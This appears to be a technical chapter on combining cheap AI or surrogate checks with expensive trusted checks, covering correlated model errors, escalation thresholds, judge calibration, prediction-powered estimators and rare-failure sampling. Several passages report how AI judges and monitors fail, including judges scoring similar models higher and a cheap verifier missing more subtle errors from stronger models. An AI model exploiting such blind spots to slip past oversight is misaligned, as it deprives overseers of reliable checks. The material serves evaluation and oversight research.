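Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, which makes them a weaker committee. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 42 per cent on HuggingFace. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time. On Helm, a rule that called in an expert only when two models disagreed would therefore miss, on average, 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

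Avoiding pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture only partly prevents shared wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HuggingFace, a typical pair that shared neither was estimated to give the same answer to about 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly known connection between the models.

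Twenty models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and each model's error was measured against a human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. In a committee of five such models, the visible variance would be 0.35v and the error variance of the average would be 0.72v. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because a mistaken human rating counts as an error for every model that rated the match correctly.

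Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent, so plain agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

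This measure is 0 for independent models with the same accuracies and rises towards 1 as their answers converge. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. More capable models also made more similar mistakes by this measure. If that trend has continued since early 2025, a committee of today's models would miss a larger share of its members' errors.

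Similarity also affects the grades models give each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

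### Making the members differ

Models in a committee are likely to make similar mistakes if they differ only in random seed or in the order of their training data. Varga-Umbrich and colleagues also tried training each model on a different random resample of the labelled data, which worked less well than reshuffling. Committees trained from scratch with different starting values gave broadly similar results. Resampling can't correct a gap or bias in the original data, so the models need data from separate sources, such as different laboratories or simulation codes.

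A member that works in a completely different way can help much more. Suppose a physics-based calculation replaces one of the five networks above, and its errors have the same variance v but are independent of the networks' errors. The error variance of the average falls from 0.84v to 0.58v, and the visible variance rises from 0.2v to 0.52v, which makes it a fairly good guide to the error. If the physics-based member's errors are typically twice as large as a network's, the error variance of the average still falls to 0.70v, but the visible variance overstates the error.

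For AI-written code, the equivalent is to run the code on test cases as well as ask several models to read it. Running it can expose a mistake that all the models missed. But if one of those models wrote the tests, the tests may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

Some evidence suggests that differences between models also help in training. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of language models and trained the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's answers. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike, probably because each had learned things the other had not.

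Trusted results can reveal errors that committee disagreement misses. Chepkasov and colleagues describe PROBE, a small classifier that uses the internal state of one atomic-force model to estimate the probability that that model's prediction is reliable. Because PROBE is trained on the model's actual errors, it can in principle detect mistakes that a whole committee would share. In tests on two types of model, it identified unreliable predictions better than committee disagreement did. But a classifier can learn to detect such mistakes only if its training data include some, so part of the budget should go to checking randomly chosen candidates on which all committee members agree.

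## Accepting, rejecting or escalating a single output

When every output needs a verdict, the buyer must decide which to accept or reject on the cheap check alone and which to escalate to the trusted check.

### Two thresholds from three costs

Suppose a trusted check costs 1, accepting a bad output costs 20 and rejecting a good one costs 5. The cheap check gives each output a probability p of passing the trusted check. Assume for now that these probabilities are calibrated, so that among outputs given probability p, a share p would pass. The expected costs are then:

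- accept: 20 × (1 − p)
- reject: 5 × p
- escalate: 1

The score p estimates the probability that an output is correct. If a false acceptance costs as much as 20 trusted checks and a false rejection as much as 5, accepting has a lower expected cost than escalating when p is above 0.95, and rejecting does when p is below 0.2. Outputs with scores in between should get the trusted check. In general, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(cost of a false acceptance) and the lower one is 1/(cost of a false rejection), with both costs measured in trusted checks. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the score is calibrated, no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost.

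The expected loss from guessing is highest at p = 0.8, where it is 4 for both accepting and rejecting. The U rule, which treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, would instead prioritize outputs with p near 0.5.

If more outputs fall between the thresholds than the budget can cover, the buyer can raise the price of a check in the formulas until few enough remain. At a price of 2, the thresholds move to 0.4 and 0.9. At a price of 4, they meet at 0.8, so no check is worth its price.

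### Calibrated scores can still be useless

Suppose 60 per cent of answers are correct and the cheap check gives every answer a probability of 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, but every answer falls between the thresholds and needs the trusted check, at a cost of 1 each. A second cheap check, also calibrated, gives 0.98 to three fifths of the answers and 0.03 to the rest. Using the second check, the buyer can accept the first group at an expected cost of 0.4 per answer and reject the second at 0.15, without any trusted checks. The average cost is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30 per answer.

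Kiyani and colleagues call this second property sharpness, and they measured it on competition mathematics problems. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the answers, and another model scored them from 0 to 1. On easy problems, the average distance of the scores from 0.5 was 0.467, close to the largest possible distance of 0.5. On the hardest problems, the average distance was 0.358, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much more.

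The scores weren't calibrated either. On the easy problems they averaged about 0.86, but 92 per cent of the answers were correct. Applying thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95 to raw scores like these would not give the intended balance of costs, so the thresholds have to be learned from trusted results.

### Selective Strong Verification

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, learns them while it runs. The user sets two targets: the share of bad answers that it may accept without a trusted check, and the share of good answers that it may reject without one. For each answer, the algorithm does the following:

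1. Get the cheap score. Above the upper threshold, plan to accept. Below the lower one, plan to reject. In between, run the trusted check.
2. With a small probability q, run the trusted check anyway on an answer that it planned to accept or reject, and follow the result.
3. If a trusted check finds a bad answer above the upper threshold, raise that threshold. If it finds a bad answer anywhere else, lower the threshold slightly.
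4. Adjust the lower threshold in the mirror-image way, using good answers.

With a target of α and a step size of η, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q or falls by ηα. The fall is also divided by q if the bad answer came from below the lower threshold. For example, suppose α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, and that of 1,000 bad answers, 100 score above the upper threshold and 900 score between the two. Random checks find about 10 of the 100, and each raises the threshold by 0.09, for a total of 0.9. The 900 each lower it by 0.001, also for a total of 0.9. The threshold therefore settles where a tenth of the bad answers score above it, which is the user's target.

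The algorithm would fail without the random checks. It would find bad answers only between the thresholds, and each one would lower the upper threshold. The lower threshold would rise for the same reason until the two met, and the algorithm would then check nothing.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, show that a system's own figures can be very misleading when they all come from the cheap check. They had GPT-4o-mini approve or reject another model's answers to school mathematics problems while they repeatedly retrained that model. The error rate estimated from the approvals stayed near 3 per cent, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large. GPT-4o-mini also approved 12 per cent of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent of those from a 14-billion-parameter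 model, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Thresholds set for one model may therefore be too lenient for its successor.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the algorithm keeps both error shares below their targets plus a margin, with a probability that the user chooses. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the cheap check. For false acceptances, the margin is

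(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where N is the number of bad answers so far and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With the settings above and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.43 after 1,000 bad answers and 0.03 after 100,000. The guarantee is therefore almost worthless for a short job.

It also covers only averages. If the target is to accept at most 15 per cent of bad answers without a check, and four fifths of the bad answers are in algebra and the rest in geometry, the algorithm can meet it by accepting 5 per cent of the bad algebra answers and 55 per cent of the bad geometry answers. The target also doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are bad. If there are 500 bad answers, the algorithm may accept 75 of them without a check. If it accepts only 200 good answers without a check, more than a quarter of its unchecked acceptances are wrong.

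In Kiyani and colleagues' own experiments, the error shares ended close to their targets. The table shows results for four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time and a program with access to the solution served as the trusted check.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Trusted checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
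| Both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both targets 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1 per cent, the algorithm used 46 per cent fewer trusted checks and solved almost as many puzzles. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive, it used 29 per cent fewer checks but lost more accuracy. It solved 60 per cent of these problems with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5 per cent with 2.8 when it checked every answer.

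The algorithm did much worse in a later test. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran it on four sets of questions with two small models as cheap checks and targets of 20 per cent. In all eight combinations it exceeded the target for accepting bad answers, letting through between 26 and 84 per cent of them. The runs were short, with 200 to 600 problems and five answers to each, so the guarantee allowed a wide margin. The cheap checks were also poor, and on competition mathematics they gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

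Hajihashemi and Shen's own algorithm learns which of the two models to consult and combines that model's score with the share of other answers to the same question that agree with the one being checked. It met both targets on all four sets and used fewer trusted checks, at 0.26 to 0.37 per answer. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing between models and how much from using agreement.

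### Setting the thresholds in advance

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the thresholds before the main job starts, using about 500 cases that people have already labelled. An AI judge predicts which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. The user chooses how often the judge must agree with people on the cases it decides, such as 90 per cent of the time. Selective Strong Verification does not control this rate.

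The method begins with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step it counts the judge's disagreements with people on the labelled cases above the threshold, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit passes the permitted rate. For example, 12 disagreements in 200 cases is 6 per cent, and the upper limit at 90 per cent confidence is 8.8 per cent, which is acceptable if the user permits 10. With 15 disagreements, the observed rate is only 7.5 per cent, but the limit is 10.5 per cent, so the threshold can't go that low.

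Several models can judge outputs in sequence. The cheapest model goes first, and any case where its confidence is too low passes to a stronger one. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the method leaves the case undecided, and a person can review it.

The judges' confidence estimates first had to be corrected. On one set of comparisons, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its own verdicts were wrong by an average of 22 percentage points, mostly because they were too high. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the results. This reduced the average error to about 10 points.

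They repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how many cases each method decided and how often it reached the target of 90 per cent agreement for summaries or 85 per cent for chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries decided | Target met | Chats decided | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's confidence at face value | 90% | 42% of runs | 95% | 0.1% of runs |
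| GPT-4, threshold from the observed rate | 58% | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| Several judges, threshold from the upper limit | 56% | 91% | 63% | 91% |

Using the upper limit instead of the observed rate made the guarantee hold about as often as it should in theory, with little change in the number of cases decided. The remaining 37 to 44 per cent of cases still need a person. With a lower target of 80 per cent for chats, the method decided 78 per cent of cases for about a fifth of the fees for sending every case to GPT-4, not counting the human work. The undecided cases were also harder for people, whose agreement averaged 82 per cent on them and 90 per cent on the others. One person's verdict on an undecided case is therefore weak evidence of the right answer.

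The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases come from the same source as the later ones, though it also held in one test where the two sets came from different chatbots. This method offers a much more useful guarantee than Selective Strong Verification for a job of a few thousand similar outputs. If the outputs arrive in a long stream whose content keeps changing, moving thresholds are safer because they don't depend on an old sample.

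### The trust-region rule in engineering

An engineer who improves a design step by step also has to decide how far to believe the surrogate. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted a classical optimization rule to this problem. The surrogate may propose a new design only within a certain distance of the current one, called the trust radius. To minimize a quantity such as drag, each step works as follows:

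1. Correct the surrogate so that its value and slope match the trusted ones at the current design.
2. Find the design within the trust radius that the surrogate rates best.
3. Run the trusted check on it, and divide the actual improvement by the predicted one.
4. Move to the new design if the trusted check found any improvement. Otherwise stay.
5. If the ratio is below 0.10, shrink the radius, for example to half the length of the step. If it is above 0.75, widen the radius, for example by doubling it. Otherwise set it to the length of the step.

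The Forrester function from the earlier example shows all three outcomes. The correction in step 1 is a straight line added to the low-fidelity function. The search below starts at x = 0.6 with a radius of 0.1.

| Current x | Radius | Proposed x | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 3.82 | 4.46 | 1.17 | accept and widen |
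| 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.793 | 2.34 | 0.67 | 0.29 | accept, radius 0.093 |
| 0.793 | 0.093 | 0.700 | 1.67 | −0.67 | −0.40 | refuse and shrink |
| 0.793 | 0.047 | 0.747 | 1.35 | 0.69 | 0.51 | accept, same radius |

In the first step, the trusted value falls from −0.15 to −4.61, more than the surrogate predicted. After four steps the value is −5.96, close to the minimum of −6.02. Unlike the two-threshold rule, this rule never accepts anything without a trusted check. The surrogate saves money by proposing better steps, so fewer are needed.

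Wherever it starts, the search provably approaches a point where the trusted function's slope is zero, provided four conditions hold. The surrogate must match the trusted function's value and slope at each current design. The trusted function must be smooth and have a lower limit. The surrogate's curvature must stay bounded. And, according to the surrogate, each step must achieve at least a fixed fraction of the improvement available from moving straight downhill. If the search accepts any improvement at all, however, the slope is guaranteed only to come arbitrarily close to zero again and again. To guarantee that the slope converges to zero, the search must also reject steps whose ratio is below some small positive minimum.

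A point with zero slope may not be the best design. For example, a search of the Forrester function that starts at x = 0.1 with a small radius will settle in a shallow dip near x = 0.14, where the value is only about −1.

Peherstorfer and colleagues explain that when the trusted check returns slopes, an additive or multiplicative correction can make any surrogate satisfy the matching condition. Many simulations and all laboratory tests return only a result. For such cases, Chaudhry and Scheinberg (2025), in *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods*, use a weaker condition. Everywhere within the radius Δ, the surrogate's error must be at most a constant times Δ², and the error in its slope at the current design must be at most a constant times Δ. The improvement available from a short step shrinks only in proportion to Δ, so once the radius is small enough, the error is too small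 to cancel that improvement. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) stresses that this condition is stricter than a good fit to the sampled points, because the accuracy has to hold throughout the region.

Comparing predicted and actual results carries over easily to AI outputs, but using a trust-region radius doesn't. Shrinking the radius works because a corrected surrogate becomes more accurate close to a design with a trusted result. Answers to different questions have no obvious distance between them, and an AI judge can be right about one answer and wrong about another that looks almost the same.

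### Partial checks of long outputs

A report with 100 factual claims may be too long to check in full. If 3 of the claims are false and a reviewer checks 10 at random, the report passes whenever all three false claims are among the 90 that nobody checked. The probability of this is

(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 0.73.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how much a pass should increase confidence in the whole output. Suppose half of all such reports contain no false claims and the other half contain three. Out of 200 reports, all 100 sound ones pass and so do about 73 of the others, so a report that passes has a 58 per cent chance of being sound. That is far below the 95 per cent needed for acceptance with the costs used above. Reaching 95 per cent would require checking 62 of the 100 claims.

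If a reviewer checks a fixed number of claims, adding true claims to an unsound document makes it more likely to pass, so a pass is weaker evidence that a document is sound. Bańka and Chudziak built artificial documents from claims with known labels and checked five claims in each. When every unsound document had two false claims, lengthening the documents from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unsound documents that passed from 22 to 88 per cent. The chance that a passing document was sound fell from 82 to 53 per cent. To keep that chance at 80 per cent or more, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. When the number of errors grew with length, with a fifth of the claims in each unsound document false, the chance fell only from 82 to 76 per cent.

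These experiments mainly confirm the formula, since the documents met its assumptions by design: the reviewer never makes a mistake, every false claim matters equally, and the errors are scattered at random. A system that anticipates the checks would violate the last assumption.

A cheap check can make a small number of expensive checks much more effective. If it ranks the 100 claims and all three false ones are among the 20 it rates lowest, expensive checks on 10 of those 20, chosen at random, let the report pass only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent when the 10 are chosen from all 100. But if all ten checks go to the low-rated claims, they will always miss a false claim that the cheap check rates highly, so a few should still go to claims outside that group.

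Applying the two-threshold rule to each claim doesn't solve the problem either, because small error rates accumulate over a long output. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts 15 per cent of false claims, independently of one another. Then a report with three false claims will keep at least one of them 39 per cent of the time. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the rule would have to accept at most 1.7 per cent of false claims, which would require a much higher upper threshold and many more trusted checks.

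## Estimating the quality of a whole batch

Deciding whether to keep using a generator requires knowing only the average quality of its designs. Errors in individual surrogate scores matter much less here, because running trusted checks on a random sample of designs lets us estimate the average error and subtract it.

### The corrected estimator

The buyer runs the cheap check on the whole batch and the trusted check on a random subset, then calculates

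estimate = average cheap score over the batch + average gap on the subset,

where a design's gap is its trusted result minus its cheap score. This is the fused estimate from earlier, written differently: with a batch average of 70 and an average gap of 66 − 72 = −6, it again gives 64.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the cheap check is. A random subset has, on average, the same gap as the whole batch, so

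expected gap = true average − average cheap score

expected estimate = average cheap score + (true average − average cheap score) = true average.

The surrogate's scores cancel, so the proof would hold even if they were random numbers. But the subset must be random, and the scores must not depend on which designs are in it. Refitting the surrogate to the 50 simulations would break the second condition. A Gaussian process refitted this way would match all 50 results exactly, so every gap, and therefore the correction, would be zero.

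Bad scores can still make the estimate less precise, because noise in the scores adds to the noise in the gaps. The remedy is the weight mentioned earlier, here called w:

estimate = trusted average on the subset + w × (cheap average over the batch − cheap average on the subset).

Setting w to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the surrogate. The best weight is r times the standard deviation of the trusted results, divided by that of the surrogate scores. This is the slope of the line that best predicts trusted results from surrogate scores. Dorner and colleagues show that, with the best weight, the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be using the trusted subset alone.

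Engineers call this method multi-fidelity Monte Carlo. Chaudhuri and Willcox's version has one weighted bracket for each low-fidelity model, and every bracket averages zero. Statisticians and AI researchers call the method prediction-powered inference, a name from 2023. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the method is older than that name. Survey statisticians know the unweighted version as the difference estimator and the weighted one as the generalized regression estimator, which goes back to the 1970s. Engineers have mostly studied how to divide a budget between models, while statisticians have focused on confidence intervals. Because the estimator is the same, each group can use the other's results.

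### What 50 simulations and 1,000 scores are worth

In the running example, 50 simulations and 1,000 surrogate scores use as much of the budget as 60 simulations. The table shows how many randomly chosen simulations would give an average as precise as the one from this combination, assuming the surrogate's scores vary as much as the simulation's.

| Correlation r | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
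| 0 | 26 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 208 | 217 |
| 0.99 | 725 | 726 |

If r is below about 0.42, 50 simulations and 1,000 scores are worth less, even with the best weight, than the 60 simulations the budget could buy instead. The earlier break-even correlation for this cost ratio was only 0.20 because it assumed that the buyer would score fewer designs when r is low. At r = 0.3, for example, 58 simulations and about 180 scores are worth 62 simulations, while 50 simulations and 1,000 scores are worth only 55.

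The choice of weight hardly matters when r is 0.9 or higher. At r = 0.5, however, a weight of 1 wastes all the money spent on the surrogate. At r = 0, it also makes the estimate about as imprecise as one based on half as many simulations and no surrogate.

The figures in the table are the same whether the buyer wants the average of these 1,000 designs or of everything the generator might produce. The second average is harder to estimate, but equally so for both methods.

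### Problems with small samples

The best weight depends on r, which the buyer usually has to estimate from the same few trusted results. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted method is guaranteed to improve on using the trusted labels alone only for large samples, although its developers wrote that it always does. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and cheap scores are free, the method helps only when r is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of trusted results. This minimum is 0.14 for 50 results and 0.24 for 20. If the surrogate is useless, the estimated weight will be slightly off zero, which adds about 2 per cent to the variance with 50 results.

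The confidence intervals are a bigger concern because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as if it were known in advance. It therefore always gives a narrower interval than the trusted results alone would, even when the true error is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with a correlation of 0.81. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true average only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

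Cross-fitting reduces this problem:

1. Split the trusted results into two random halves.
2. Calculate the weight from the first half and use it to make an estimate from the second.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two estimates.

Each weight is now applied to data that were not used to calculate it, so the estimate is unbiased. However, each weight depends on half as many results, which raises the minimum r for bell-curve data to 0.21 with 50 results and 0.35 with 20. On the protein data, the cross-fitted estimate needed at least 20 labels to be more accurate than the labels alone, although 8 should be enough according to the bell-curve rule. Taking the weight from an earlier batch of similar designs avoids the problem, because a weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased even if the weight is poor.

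Cross-fitting also helps when the predictor has to be trained on the trusted results. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), where a tenth of the items had trusted results, intervals meant to cover the truth 95 per cent of the time did so only about 87 per cent of the time without cross-fitting. Cross-fitting brought coverage back to within about a percentage point of the target.

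Pass or fail verdicts can also make the correction look more certain than it is. If the surrogate and the simulation agree on all 50 designs, every gap is zero and the usual formula gives the correction zero uncertainty. But a surrogate that disagreed with the simulation on 6 per cent of designs overall would still agree with it on all 50 about 5 per cent of the time. The buyer should therefore allow for a disagreement rate of up to about 6 per cent.

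### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Developers sometimes have human labels only for an older batch of answers, which may contain a different share of correct ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 for this situation. It uses the labelled answers only to estimate how often the AI judge approves correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones:

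share correct = (share approved − approval rate for wrong answers) / (approval rate for correct answers − approval rate for wrong answers).

For example, suppose a judge approves 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. In a new batch where 60 per cent of the answers are correct, it will approve 66 per cent. The formula correctly gives (66 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 60 per cent. Suppose the developer instead uses the unweighted corrected estimator with labels from an old batch in which 80 per cent of the answers were correct. The judge approves 78 per cent of that batch, so the gap is +2 points and the estimate for the new batch is 68 per cent.

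When the labels come from the right batch, the error-rate correction is much less precise than the alternatives. With 200 random labels and unlimited free judgements in this example, its standard error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the labels alone and 2.7 for the corrected estimator with the best weight. Lee and colleagues reduce the error by choosing how many correct and how many wrong answers to label, but that makes little difference here.

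The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both batches. This can fail badly when the batches come from different models, as it did for GPT-4o-mini in the experiments by Rajput and colleagues. Even a few dozen labels from the new batch would help detect a change in the error rates.

With very few labels, it may be worth accepting a small bias to lower the variance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a range suggested by the labelled data. For example, if the judge catches 8 of 10 known failures, the method keeps its detection rate between about 0.60 and 0.88. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's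 confidence and using separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were very few labels.

### Checking some items more often than others

A random subset wastes checks if the surrogate is very accurate on most designs and poor on a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues give each item its own probability of a trusted check and then correct for the uneven sampling:

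estimate = average over all items of [cheap score + (gap / probability of a check, if the item was checked)].

An item with a 4 per cent chance of being checked is checked one time in 25, and its gap then counts 25 times. Over many repetitions, its gap therefore counts once on average, as it should. This works for any probabilities above zero.

The best probability of giving an item a trusted check is proportional to the typical size of the cheap check's error on that item (the square root of the expected squared error). Items whose typical error is above a threshold always get a trusted check.

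Suppose the surrogate's typical error is 2 points on 900 designs and 10 points on the other 100. With 50 checks available, each of the 900 should have a 3.6 per cent chance of being checked and each of the 100 an 18 per cent chance, which puts about 32 checks in the first group and 18 in the second. The part of the variance that comes from the surrogate's errors is then about the same as it would be with 87 checks chosen uniformly at random.

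The result depends on knowing where the surrogate's errors are. If its estimated uncertainty is instead high for 100 of the designs it predicts accurately and low for all those it predicts inaccurately, the estimate from the 50 checks is still unbiased, but only about as precise as one from 37 random checks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Their strong rater was another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged each pair ten times, with the answers in both orders. They treated its majority verdict as the truth. The weak rater was Gemma 3 4B, a small model they had fine-tuned on other comparisons to predict Gemini's verdicts. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, their method needed about 40 per cent of the budget that the strong rater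 alone would have needed.

Most of that saving came from combining the two raters, and choosing items by uncertainty did only slightly better than choosing them at random. The same was true on a set of answers with supporting documents, where people were the strong raters and an 11-billion-parameter T5 model was the weak one. Choosing by uncertainty helped more when Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only the Chatbot Arena comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty.

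The gain is small for two reasons. First, sampling rates can't differ much between items when the rater is predicting a yes or no verdict. A calibrated rater's typical error is 0.5 when it gives a probability of 0.5 and still 0.22 when it gives 0.95, so the less certain item gets checked only 2.3 times as often. Second, the raters' uncertainty estimates were poor. A policy that used the actual errors, which nobody would know in practice, often did much better.

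The 40 per cent figure also relied on settings taken from comparisons between other models. Without such data, Angelopoulos and colleagues sent the first 200 items to the strong rater to work out the settings, and the later savings were smaller. The models are also old (late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025). Newer raters may agree more or less closely with each other, so the size of the saving may differ. For a first evaluation, random sampling with the best weight is the safer choice.

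### Finding rare failures

Random checks are hopeless for measuring a very low failure rate. If one design in 100,000 fails, estimating the rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 10 million random checks. Importance sampling reduces this number by using the cheap model to decide where to look, while the trusted check still decides what counts as a failure:

1. Run the cheap model on many inputs and note where it predicts failure.
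2. Build a new sampling distribution that favours those regions.
3. Draw inputs from the new distribution and run the trusted check on them.
4. Weight each failure by the input's ordinary probability divided by its probability under the new distribution.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trusted checks.

Peherstorfer and colleagues classify this as a form of filtering. The estimate is unbiased if every input that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

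Suppose a part faces a million equally likely load cases and the surrogate flags 10,000 of them as likely failures. The engineer runs 100 simulations, drawing each from the flagged cases with probability 0.9 and from all cases otherwise. This makes each flagged case about 90 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, so a failure there has a weight of 1/90. If 40 simulations fail, all on flagged cases, the estimated failure rate is (40/90)/100, or 0.44 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 15,000 simulations to achieve the same standard error.

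But an unflagged case is only a tenth as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, so a failure there has a weight of 10. One such failure would raise the estimate above 10 per cent. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of unflagged cases fail, which makes the true failure rate 0.94 per cent. About 95 times in 100, the engineer will find none of these failures and report roughly 0.44 per cent, with a small standard error and no sign that the estimate is too low. The other 5 times, the estimate will be more than ten times too high, so the estimates average out to the true rate even though almost every one is badly wrong.

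Drawing half of the simulations from all the cases would reduce the weight of an unflagged failure from 10 to 2. If there were no unflagged failures, the standard error would rise to about 0.08 points. This increase is acceptable unless the surrogate has already proved reliable at finding failures.

AI developers have started using importance sampling to measure rare mistakes by language models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took several school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They had no model that could predict failures with little computation, so they started with random versions and then shifted the sampling several times towards names and numbers that appeared in the failures. They also mixed in some draws from the original distribution to limit the importance weights.

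The method worked because the failures were concentrated. On one problem about coloured balls, 82 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, importance sampling needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling for the same precision. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another problem, it needed between 3.7 and 16 times fewer runs, and the reduction was larger when more answers went into each majority vote. Two models that were more than 99.9 per cent accurate on that problem had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 per cent.

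These conditions were favourable because the correct answers were known, so reaching a verdict took no extra work, and the probability of each version was easy to calculate. Kim and colleagues also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples and gives an estimate of zero.

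Comparing two estimates that rely on different assumptions can reveal some of these errors. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that samples answers from a version of the model altered to fail much more often. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures. The method uses these failures to extrapolate back to the original model's failure rate, assuming that the logarithm of the rate changes linearly. It then makes a second estimate by reweighting the same failures with importance sampling, which doesn't need that assumption but can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that at least one is wrong.

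A failure rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that the same reweighting can estimate conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases.

### Testing whether a batch meets a standard

Sometimes the buyer only needs to know whether a fault rate is acceptable, and can stop checking once the evidence is strong enough. If the buyer recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every check and stops when it looks decisive, too many decisions will be wrong, because each recalculation is another chance to stop on a misleading result. A sequential test accounts for these repeated chances with a stopping rule set in advance.

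Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, developed a sequential test called SCALE that combines AI and human checks. It decides between two possible fault rates, such as 10 and 20 per cent:

1. Acquire a fixed number of items.
2. For each item, get either a human check or an AI check. After an AI check, sometimes add a human check, with a probability that depends on the AI's verdict and on which fault rate the evidence so far favours.
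3. After each check, update a running total of the evidence: the logarithm of how much more likely the results are under one fault rate than under the other.
4. Stop when the total crosses an upper or lower limit.
5. If the items run out first, apply a final test chosen in advance.

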